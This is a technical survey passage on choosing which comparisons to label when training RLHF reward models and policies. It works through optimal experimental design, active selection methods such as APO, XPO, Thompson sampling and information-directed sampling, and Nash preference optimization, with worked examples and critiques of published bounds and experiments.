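Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $Y\log p + (1-Y)\log(1-p)$. Its first derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(Y-p)z$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)zz^\top$. The *Fisher information* is the expected second derivative with its sign reversed. Since $Y$ has dropped out, the expectation changes nothing:

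$$I(z) = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred and 0.0475 when one has a 95% chance, so a near-certain label carries about a fifth of the information. The factor $zz^\top$ represents which combination of weights the label helps estimate and how strongly the two responses differ on it. In the uninformative comparisons described earlier, $z$ is close to zero for the answer and its paraphrase, and $p(1-p)$ is small for the good answer and the garbled one.

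Information from independent labels adds up to a matrix $H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)z_iz_i^\top$. To see how $H$ limits the error, take the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, at which the first derivatives sum to zero. Expanding that sum around the true $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx H^{-1}\sum_i (Y_i - p_i)z_i$$

The sum on the right has covariance $H$, so the error has covariance $H^{-1}HH^{-1} = H^{-1}$. The estimated score gap $z^\top\hat\theta$ of any comparison, labeled or not, therefore has a standard error of

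$$\mathrm{SE}(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

This is an approximation for large samples. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) restates a bound for finite samples from earlier work. With probability $1-\delta$, the error stays below $2.4\,\mathrm{SE}(z)\sqrt{\log(2(2+m)/\delta)}$, where $m$ is the number of distinct comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, that is 7.8 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96. The bound requires that earlier labels did not influence which comparisons the developer chose.

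### D-optimal and G-optimal design

A *design* assigns each candidate comparison a share of the labels. The best design makes the matrix $H$ as large as possible, but there are several ways to measure a matrix's size.

*D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of $H$. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid formed by the plausible values of $\theta$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$. Adding one label multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$, so a developer who adds labels one at a time would pick the comparison with the largest product of label variance, $p(1-p)$, and squared standard error, $z^\top H^{-1}z$.

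*G-optimal* design minimises the largest value of $z^\top H^{-1}z$ over all candidates, which makes the least certain score gap as certain as possible.

Both criteria depend on $p$, which depends on the unknown $\theta$. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing $p(1-p)$ with a lower bound that is the same for every comparison. A developer can then compute the design from the features alone, before buying any labels. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solution for designs of this kind. They showed that the largest value of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ under the best design is exactly $d$, where $V = \sum_z \lambda_z zz^\top$ and $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels for comparison $z$. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings of several responses and show that some optimal design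 uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct questions, however many are available.

### A rare kind of prompt

Suppose 99% of prompts inform one weight and the other 1% inform a second weight. Each comparison has $z = (1,0)$ or $z = (0,1)$, the two responses in each comparison are close to equally likely to win, and the budget is 1,000 labels. Random selection assigns about 990 labels to the common prompts and 10 to the rare ones. The rare weight has information $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$ and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{2.5} = 0.63$. The table compares random selection with an even split, which is the D-optimal and G-optimal design here, and with the split that minimises the average variance over prompts.

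| Design | Common and rare labels | Standard error, common | Standard error, rare | Average variance over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 990 and 10 | 0.064 | 0.632 | 0.0080 |
| Even split | 500 and 500 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.0080 |
| Lowest average variance | 909 and 91 | 0.066 | 0.210 | 0.0048 |

If the true score gap on the rare prompts is 0.5, random selection misidentifies the better response about one time in five, while the even split almost never does. Random selection would need 50,000 labels to estimate the rare weight as well as the even split does with 1,000, so the even split is 50 times as data-efficient on the worst prompt.

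Averaged over prompts, the even split has the same variance as random selection, because the improvement on 1% of prompts exactly cancels the loss on the other 99%. Even the third design, which is meant to reduce this average, has a gain of only 1.7.

The tie follows from a general identity. If a developer draws comparisons at random from the same distribution on which the reward model will be used, the average of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over that distribution is $\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}V) = d$. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem shows that $d$ is also the *largest* value under the optimal design. So when all contests are equally close, random selection achieves on average what optimal design guarantees for every comparison. Optimal design can achieve a lower average than $d$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

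Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example with $L$ questions, only one of which involves a certain feature. After $n$ rounds, their analysis gives a largest squared error of order $dL/n$ for uniform sampling and $d^2/n$ for the optimal design, ignoring logarithmic factors. The optimal design's advantage grows with $L/d$, the number of questions per feature, but this is again a comparison of errors on the worst question.

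Their experiments measure the average number of wrongly ordered pairs of answers per question. In one, they took 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's dataset, compressed the text into 36 features and simulated the raters. Their method needed 300 labels to match what the closest baselines, including uniform sampling, reached with 1,000. In another experiment, with random vectors in place of text and rankings of four answers, the method needed 60 rounds instead of 100. These savings are real, but the simulated raters followed exactly the linear model that the method assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that uniform sampling is known to compete well when the features already cover their space fairly evenly.

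### What a fixed design can guarantee

A developer ultimately wants good responses, so some theorists measure the loss from relying on the estimated reward. They give the learner a set of candidate responses to each prompt and let it pick the one with the highest estimated score. The loss is the largest shortfall over all prompts:

$$R(T) = \max_x \max_y \big[r(x,y) - r(x,\hat y_T(x))\big]$$

where $\hat y_T(x)$ is the learner's pick after $T$ labels. Unlike cumulative regret, this measure ignores the quality of the responses that raters see along the way.

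Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that, for this loss, a design fixed in advance is close to the best possible. Their method computes an approximately optimal design from the features, sends all the chosen comparisons to raters and fits $\theta$ once. If the weights and features both have length at most 1, the expected loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. They also prove that every method has a loss of at least $de^{-5}/(4\sqrt{T})$ on some problem, if $d \geq 16$ and $T \geq d^2$. Halving the worst-case loss therefore takes about four times as many labels.

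Choosing the whole batch before any labels arrive is convenient for a developer, since raters work in parallel and vendors deliver weekly. The two bounds do not establish that this loses little efficiency, because they match only in how they grow. With 1,000 features and a million labels, the lower bound is 0.0017 and the upper bound is about 87. Scores in this setting can differ by at most 2, and the upper bound falls below that only after several billion labels. A method that chose comparisons in response to earlier labels could be far more efficient without contradicting either bound.

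Scheid and colleagues also consider a setting where prompts arrive one at a time and the learner chooses only which two responses to compare. If an adversary chooses the prompts, no method is guaranteed to reduce its loss. For instance, one weight might matter only for the last prompt, when the learner has a single label left. A developer who chooses from an entire stored pool of prompts avoids this problem. The main paper supports the method only with theory and has no experiments.

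### Choosing each prompt after seeing earlier labels

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier labels to choose each new comparison. In each round, its algorithm, APO, fits $\hat\theta$ to the labels so far and computes $H$ at that estimate, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the result invertible. APO then searches all prompts and all pairs of responses for the comparison with the largest standard error, and a rater labels it. After $T$ rounds, APO averages its estimates of $\theta$ and, for each prompt, picks the response with the highest score under that average.

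Das and colleagues prove that the loss $R(T)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the shortfall on any prompt by the error in $\hat\theta$ times the standard error of the comparison between the best response and the learner's pick. APO may never have collected a label for that comparison, but it always chooses the comparison with the largest standard error, so the one chosen in each round had a standard error at least as large. Each label shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, and in $d$ dimensions uncertainty can stay large in only a limited number of directions. The standard errors of the chosen comparisons must therefore fall, and the others must fall too because they are no larger.

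The bound is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. The bound also grows with the permitted length of $\theta$. $\kappa$ is 9.5 if score gaps cannot exceed 2, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10, and the same guarantee then requires at least 2,300 times as many labels. Larger gaps require more labels because a rater who always picks the same response reveals little about how much better it is.

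Das and colleagues prove a negative result for random selection. They construct $N$ prompts with two responses each, where the first response is always better. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ on every prompt except one, where it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the score gap is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. Suppose the learner draws $T$ prompts at random, misses the exceptional one and sees the first response win every time. The best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are then $(\alpha,0)$. These weights rank the responses correctly on every other prompt, but give a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the exceptional one, so the learner picks the worse response there and incurs a loss of $\alpha/2$.

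Setting $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ makes raters so consistent that this happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. With $N = 100{,}000$ prompts and $T = 1{,}000$ labels, that probability is at least 98%. The loss is 11.5 on the one odd prompt but about 0.0001 averaged over all prompts.

The gap that Das and colleagues call constant is constant only when the budget is far smaller than the number of prompts. If the developer keeps buying labels for the same pool, random selection will eventually reach the odd prompt. The theorem therefore shows only that a small random sample can miss a prompt on which the learned reward is badly wrong, under a loss that counts that one prompt as much as all the others together.

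APO would label the odd prompt first or second, because after one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt is the least certain. However, APO's general guarantee doesn't show that it succeeds with 1,000 labels, because $\kappa$ is about $N^2$, or ten billion, in this example, which makes the bound far too large.

In their experiments, Das and colleagues use a simpler version of APO that omits $p(1-p)$ from the matrix, works in batches and chooses among existing pairs of responses. Unlike BatchBALD, it scores each pair in a batch separately.

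The first experiment trains GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the rater. APO chose 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them predicted preferences more accurately than one trained on a random 40%, a data efficiency gain of more than a factor of 8. Das and colleagues connect this result to their theorem about random selection, but the theorem is about the worst prompt, while accuracy on a test set is an average. They also trained policies on both kinds of reward model, and the policy based on 10% of the pool chosen by APO beat the one based on a random 40% in 60% of contests.

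The second experiment uses Anthropic's dialogue data and Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Das and colleagues sorted the comparisons by quality gap, as measured by a separate reward model. They then built a training pool of 8,000 comparisons in which 56% were close pairs and 12.5% had a wide gap, compared with about 43% and 19% in the data they had sorted. They acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly on such a pool. With 2,000 labels each, APO's policy beat the policy from random selection in 60% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by the same reward model used to measure the gaps. The result shows that selection can help when a pool contains many close pairs, but it probably overstates the gain on ordinary data.

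### Reducing only the uncertainty that matters

Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal and G-optimal design are unsuited to preferences because both reduce uncertainty about score gaps without considering how far those gaps are from zero. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 in one comparison, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5, and 0.2 in another, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. A G-optimal method would select the first because its interval is wider. But that whole interval is above zero, so we already know which response is better. The second interval includes zero, so a label there could still settle which response is better.

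They therefore set the learner a different task, which is to predict the winner of every comparison correctly with probability $1-\delta$. Their design minimises the largest standard error relative to the size of the gap:

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda,\theta)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}$$

where $H(\lambda,\theta)$ is the information per label under the design $\lambda$. This is not the same as labeling the closest pairs. A gap can be hard to determine because it is small, but the labels that determine it best may come from other comparisons that involve the same weights more strongly.

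The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with labels from a G-optimal design. In each later round, it computes a new design from the latest estimate, collects labels, drops every comparison whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero, and halves the threshold. At the end, raters label all the chosen comparisons again, and the algorithm fits the final reward model to the new labels only, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for labels that influenced the selection. This relabeling doubles the cost of the main rounds.

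The number of labels is at most of order $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, plus terms that don't depend on how small the gaps are. The earlier guarantees are for the worst case, whereas this bound is smaller when the problem is easy. Zhao and Jun also derive a lower bound for any method that meets the same standard. If no gap exceeds 3, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the main factor in the lower bound. If gaps reach 10, the ratio can be about 2,750.

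The additional terms are large in practice. Zhao and Jun's formula requires more than five million labels in the opening round for a problem with 100 comparisons and 15 features, at 95% confidence. When they tested the algorithm on a problem of that size, they used 75 labels in the opening round and kept all the earlier labels for the final fit.

They also propose a simpler rule that picks the comparison with the largest *remaining uncertainty*, the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. In the example above, this is −1 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second. They show the advantage with $d$ weights, each with its own comparison, where every gap is 1 except for one small gap $\epsilon$. A rule that always picks the largest standard error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops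 collecting labels for the easy comparisons and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 weights and a small gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

About half of the 200 labels go to a single comparison in which choosing the worse response would lower the reward by only 0.1. Whether that is a good use of money depends on what the reward model is for. Zhao and Jun object to Das and colleagues' loss because it ignores mistakes in ranking the second-best and third-best responses, and a reward model should rank all of them. But policy training responds to the size of score differences, so reversing two nearly equal responses changes little. Zhao and Jun's guarantee also requires that no comparison be an exact tie, and the number of labels needed grows without limit as the smallest gap approaches zero.

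In their main test, Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's data with features from a small Gemma 2 model and trained only the final layer. They collected labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their simple rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. This pattern supports their argument, since the simple rule combines the two criteria.

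The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, the new rule did better than every alternative at all three budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Zhao and Jun tested the full algorithm on artificial data in which 40 of the 100 comparisons had small gaps, and those 40 all depended on the same extra direction. After about 10,000 labels, and again after about 20,000, the algorithm had settled more comparisons than any of the five alternatives. Choosing the closest pairs did much worse than every other method because it spent its labels on those 40 comparisons and learned little about the other directions. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve the policy.

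### What the assumptions exclude

All these results treat the features $\phi$ as fixed, but engineers usually train the whole reward model, which changes $\phi$. A comparison that looked redundant under the old features may then be informative under the new ones. A developer can recompute the features after each round, but the proofs don't cover that. Zhao and Jun freeze the lower layers in their tests partly to keep the experiments consistent with the theory.

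Real feature lists are also long. Mukherjee and colleagues started from text embeddings of 768 numbers and compressed them to 6 or 10 before combining the question's numbers with the answer's. Without compression, $d$ would be 768, and the condition $T \geq d^2$ in the theorems of Scheid and colleagues would require about 590,000 labels, several times as many as Anthropic collected for its early assistant.

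A wrong choice model can do more harm, because it can make a selected sample worse than a random one. Suppose the only feature is length, and people prefer the longer of two responses unless it is enormously longer, in which case they prefer the shorter. A linear score can't represent this. If a design omits $p(1-p)$, the comparisons with the largest differences in length count as the most informative, so all the labels come from those comparisons and the fitted score favors shorter responses. A random sample would contain mostly ordinary differences, and the score fitted to it would be right on most prompts. The developer might not notice the mistake, because so few kinds of comparison provide little data for checking the model.

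Das and colleagues partly address this with a version of APO that doesn't assume linear scores or the Bradley–Terry model. It works with any set of preference functions that contains the true one. Its loss still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but how quickly also depends on how complex the set is. However, for each candidate comparison, it has to find the two functions that disagree most while still fitting the labels. Nobody can do this exactly for a neural network, but an ensemble is a rough substitute.

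The theory also treats repeated labels on one comparison as independent draws. Zhao and Jun's artificial test used 10,000 labels on 100 comparisons, an average of 100 per comparison. Asking one person the same question 100 times would provide less information than 100 independent draws, and 100 different people may disagree for reasons that a single $\theta$ can't describe.

Computing the design is a smaller obstacle. The usual method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, repeatedly finds the candidate with the largest $z^\top V^{-1}z$ and shifts some of the labels to it. With 100,000 prompts and 120 pairs per prompt, each step searches 12 million candidates. Rankings are harder because there are 41 billion ways to choose four items from 1,000. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) search only a random subset at each step. An approximate design need not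 lose much accuracy. In the analysis by Scheid and colleagues, if a design's largest $z^\top V^{-1}z$ is 50% above the optimum, their bound on the loss rises by at most 50%.

A more serious limit is that a design can only choose among responses that exist when the developer computes it, which leaves out those the policy produces later. Labeling those later responses requires choosing comparisons while the policy changes. The theory for that setting involves regret and *optimism*, the practice of trying responses whose scores might be high.

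## Theory of exploring while the policy learns

If the policy trains while labels are still arriving, each label changes the policy and therefore which responses it generates for raters to compare next. Raters can only compare what the policy generates, and it may never generate the best response.

### Responses that never appear

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the better one scores 0.5 higher. The reference policy gives the better one a probability of 1 in 100,000. Switching to it completely would incur a KL penalty of $\beta \log 100{,}000$, or 0.115 when $\beta = 0.01$, so the switch would still raise the training objective by 0.385. But a developer who samples two responses at a time from the reference policy will need about 50,000 comparisons, on average, to see the better one. Until then, every comparison contains the common response twice, so the two log-ratios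 in the DPO loss are equal. The loss is then the same for every policy, and the labels provide no training signal.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this trap exists. The paper uses the term *passive* exploration for simply sampling both responses from the current policy. It shows that online DPO can fail for as many as $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds in a problem with two responses. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds, with a fixed chance that every policy over that whole period falls short of the best by at least 1/8. With $\beta = 0.05$ the formula gives six rounds, so the result only matters when the penalty is weak enough for the policy to move far. The failure occurs even though every label is on-policy. Fresh labels improved Anthropic's assistant, but they can't help with a response that the policy doesn't produce.

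*Coverage* describes how well the sampled responses represent those that other policies would give. For a single prompt, two measures of it are

$$C_{\mathrm{ref}} = \max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the policies that training could produce and $\mu$ over all ways of sampling responses. $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how badly the reference policy can underrepresent a response. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which Xie and colleagues call *coverability*, measures the same for the best possible sampler. In the example, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is about 100,000 but $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2, because a sampler could toss a fair coin between the two responses. Deliberate exploration has most to offer when the two numbers are this far apart.

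Real prompts have far more than two responses. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy gives to each. In the worst case, each response has some policy that always produces it, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the number of responses, which is about $10^{47}$ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is much smaller if the policies are similar or if each spreads its probability over many responses.

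### Three goals for the same labels

Which comparison is best depends on the goal. Take three responses to one prompt, with independent errors in their estimated scores:

| Response | Estimated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | −2.0 | 0.6 |

To learn the reward everywhere, a developer should compare B with C, because the gap between their scores has the largest standard error, 0.78. To find the best response, they should compare A with B, since C has almost no chance of being best. To keep regret low while users read the answers, they should mostly show A and show B only as often as the information gained justifies.

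Low regret also leads to a good final policy. If the total shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 100, then a policy picked at random from those rounds has an average shortfall of 0.01. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this conversion as possible under suitable conditions. A good final policy doesn't imply low regret, because a learner can find the best response quickly by showing people many bad ones.

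A learner that tries to learn everything can waste labels. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) imagine a shop that can display any number of products to a customer whose tastes are unknown. The best display is the whole range. A learner that values all information about the customer would still withhold the favourite product to discover the second favourite, then withhold both to discover the third, and so on.

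### Optimism

A greedy rule picks A, which has the highest estimate. If B is really worth 1.2, the greedy rule may never discover it, because labels on A give no information about B. An *optimistic* rule instead gives each response the highest score that is still plausible given the data. With a bound of one standard error, B gets 1.3 and A gets 1.1, so the rule picks B, and the new labels help show whether B is as good as hoped. With a bound of less than half a standard error, the rule would pick A.

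Nobody can compute such a bound for every response a language model might write. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, gets around this by adding one term to the DPO loss. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. A rater compares them, and the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\left\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)\right\}$$

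The first sum is the exploration bonus, weighted by $\alpha$. Minimising this sum makes the reference policy's responses less likely. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss.

It isn't obvious that this counts as optimism. The formula behind DPO, rearranged, is

$$\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the penalised objective can reach on prompt $x$. The less probability a policy gives to $\tilde y$, the higher this value must be. So a policy that avoids the reference responses amounts to a guess that much better ones exist, and the bonus favours policies that make this guess as long as they still fit the labels.

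In the two-response problem, the DPO loss is flat until the rare response appears, so only the bonus changes the policy. It moves probability to the rare response, a rater sees that response in the next rounds, and the labels then confirm or correct the change. With only two responses, probability taken from one must go to the other. In a language model, it could go to any other response, including gibberish. The bonus does not direct it, so the responses the policy samples next depend on how the network generalises.

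Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of labels of order

$$T \approx \frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|\,(V+R)^2\,e^{4R}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $R$ is the range of the scores, and $V$ limits how large $\beta$ times a log-ratio can get. The bound contains no $e^{1/\beta}$, so XPO avoids the trap whenever coverability is modest. It does contain $e^{4R}$, which is about 3,000 when scores span 2 points and $2 \times 10^{17}$ when they span 10. Some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable under Bradley–Terry, for the same reason that APO's bound grows with the score gaps. The theorem also sets $\alpha$ from $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which nobody knows for a language model, so a developer has to tune it.

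Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three large rounds of collection and a preference model as the rater. On two chat benchmarks, XPO was slightly behind DPO without the bonus after the first round but ahead after the third, by 29.4% to 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 27.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard. They warn that retraining with a different random seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points, so a lead of about 2 points is weak evidence. They also found XPO comparable to a model trained on four times as many generated responses, but this isn't a fourfold gain in data efficiency because the ratio counts responses rather than labels.

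Two other groups independently added similar bonuses to DPO at about the same time, in self-exploring language models (SELM) and value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). According to Xie and colleagues, both groups saw benefits from exploration in their experiments. But the theory for both methods is weaker. VPO's guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, and SELM has no bound on the number of labels.

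### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling picks each response with the probability that it is best, given the data. The learner draws one plausible set of scores at random and picks the response with the highest score. With an ensemble of reward models, it can draw one model and pick the response that model ranks highest.

In the example, the gap between B and A has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.51$. If the errors are normally distributed, Thompson sampling draws a higher value for B than for A, and so picks B, about 35% of the time. The developer doesn't need to choose the width of a bound. As labels accumulate, the draws vary less and Thompson sampling gradually stops picking the weaker response.

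Because a comparison needs two responses, *double* Thompson sampling draws twice and compares the winners. Here both draws would have the same winner 55% of the time. Comparing a response with itself provides no information, so the usual remedy is to repeat the second draw until a different response wins. C is almost never compared, even though its score is the least certain, because no plausible draw puts it first.

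A service that learns from its own users can skip redrawing when both responses are the same, because showing the best response twice adds no regret. A developer who pays raters should require two different responses, or a growing share of the money will go to comparisons that provide no information.

Optimism and Thompson sampling share a weakness, which Russo and Van Roy illustrate with a search problem. Exactly one of 1,024 options gives a reward. The learner can play one option, or split a play evenly among several and receive a share of the reward if the right one is among them. The expected reward is the same either way. But a split can never be the best play, so both methods try one option at a time and may need about a thousand plays. A learner that tests half of the remaining options at a time needs ten. The equivalent of a split in RLHF would be a pair of mediocre responses that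 differ only in the one respect the learner is unsure about. A method that only shows candidates for the best response will never collect a preference on that pair.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's alternative weighs what a choice costs against what it teaches. In each round, *information-directed sampling* chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of the available actions that minimise the information ratio:

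$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret and $g(\pi)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best. A costly action is acceptable if it teaches enough.

The expected regret is 0.119 for picking A and 0.319 for picking B. Suppose A is so well known that picking it again reveals nothing, while picking B provides $g$ units of information. If the learner picks B with probability $q$, the ratio is $(0.119 + 0.2q)^2/(qg)$, which for any $g$ is smallest at $q = 0.119/0.2 = 0.59$. Information-directed sampling therefore picks B 59% of the time, compared with 35% for Thompson sampling.

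It also gives weight to information that becomes useful only after several observations. For example, suppose a learner chooses between a safe option that succeeds half the time and an unknown one that succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the learner gives the better case a probability below 1/4, one success with the unknown option cannot change which option looks best. A rule that counts only immediate improvements in the decision will then never try the unknown option. In RLHF, a single label is usually also too weak to change the decision on its own.

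Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt the idea to preferences. Their algorithm adds the two quantities instead of dividing them:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{value of }\pi\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I_t\big(\chi;\ \text{the round's data under }\pi\big)$$

The second term is the information that the round's data would provide about a target $\chi$. A rater compares a response from $\pi_t$ with one from a fixed baseline policy. Only the shortfall of $\pi_t$ counts as regret, so the baseline's responses add no regret in the theory, although real users would have to read them too.

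Qi and colleagues prove that the regret for a contextual dueling bandit with $d$ features grows like $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the set of possible rewards. The bound they cite for an earlier Thompson-sampling method is $d\sqrt{T}$, which is about 32 times as large when $d = 1{,}000$. For reinforcement learning with many steps and linear rewards, they cite another Thompson-sampling bound that grows like $d^{17/2}$. These comparisons are inexact because Qi and colleagues bound *Bayesian* regret, an average over problems drawn from the learner's prior, whereas the $d^{17/2}$ bound holds for any fixed problem.

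There are also reasons to doubt that the new bound describes how many labels a learner needs. It holds only for sufficiently large $T$, after an unspecified number of initial rounds that may exceed any realistic budget. It also assumes that the learner's beliefs eventually converge to the truth, which is partly what a theory of exploration ought to establish. More seriously, the "data" in the information term include each response's numerical reward, which the learner never observes. The proof adds up the information from all rounds as if the learner had recorded those rewards, but the learner's record contains only responses and labels. This step would be sound if the learner observed rewards, but it appears to leave a gap when the learner observes only choices.

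Qi and colleagues set the target $\chi$ to the whole environment, or to a coarser copy that ignores small differences. Even the coarser copy includes the rewards of responses that no good policy would give, whereas Russo and Van Roy's ratio counts only information about which action is best. However, this target leads to a simpler algorithm, which adds a bonus to the reward wherever plausible environments disagree and uses ordinary PPO to maximise the sum.

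### Why RLHF may need few labels

In early RLHF experiments, learners solved control tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, offer an explanation based on the division of work in training.

Their algorithm works in phases, each of which starts by measuring which directions in feature space earlier policies have covered. Raters then compare behaviour sampled from those policies with behaviour from a fixed baseline policy, and the algorithm fits a linear reward to the labels. That reward stays fixed through a long series of policy updates, during which any action in a poorly covered direction earns a bonus equal to the highest possible total reward. The next policy therefore explores those directions, and the next labels cover them.

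Only fitting the reward uses labels. Suppose training has 10 phases, each with 1,000 labels and 100 policy updates, and each update needs 10,000 samples. Training then uses 10,000 labels and 10 million samples, or one label per 1,000 samples.

That explains why labels are few compared with samples, but not why 10,000 of them should be enough, or whether chosen comparisons need fewer than random ones. The same division of work exists in InstructGPT's pipeline, which had no exploration bonus. Du and colleagues also have to assume a suitable baseline policy. If its behaviour always matched the learner's in some respect, the comparisons would never show how much raters care about that respect. (Ji, He and Gu address the number of labels more directly, with a learner that can decline to ask for one.)

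### Preferences that follow no single reward

Everything so far assumes that a score explains the raters' choices. Suppose instead that a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three responses the same score and predict even odds in every comparison.

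One remedy is to treat alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that raters prefer, with a KL penalty on both. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy can beat. In the example, without the penalty, a policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time, while a policy that mixes the three answers equally wins half the time against every opponent. The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's own lowest win rate against any opponent, which is 1/3 for always answering A and 0 for the equal mixture.

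*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that passive exploration can also fail in iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which repeatedly moves the policy a limited step toward responses that beat its current ones. On a problem constructed in the paper, with $\beta = 0.01$, INPO has at least a 95% chance of making no useful progress even with 900 million sampled pairs.

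XPO's bonus isn't enough to fix this, because there is no single reward to be optimistic about. The learner also has to find the opponents that would expose its weaknesses, and its own responses may never resemble theirs. Nan and colleagues' method, ENPO, therefore trains a second policy, the *explorer*, to supply responses. Each round has three steps:

1. Pair responses from an earlier policy with responses from the explorer, and estimate from labels how often each one beats the current policy.
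2. Update the policy to fit these estimates, with a term that makes its own recent responses more likely.
3. Choose a new explorer whose responses would reveal the largest remaining disagreement between the policy and some alternative, relative to their disagreement on the pairs already collected.

The added term in the second step has the opposite sign from XPO's bonus. It keeps the policy close to where it was and leaves exploration to the explorer. In a linear model, the ratio in the third step is essentially $z^\top V^{-1}z$, the quantity that optimal design is meant to keep small.

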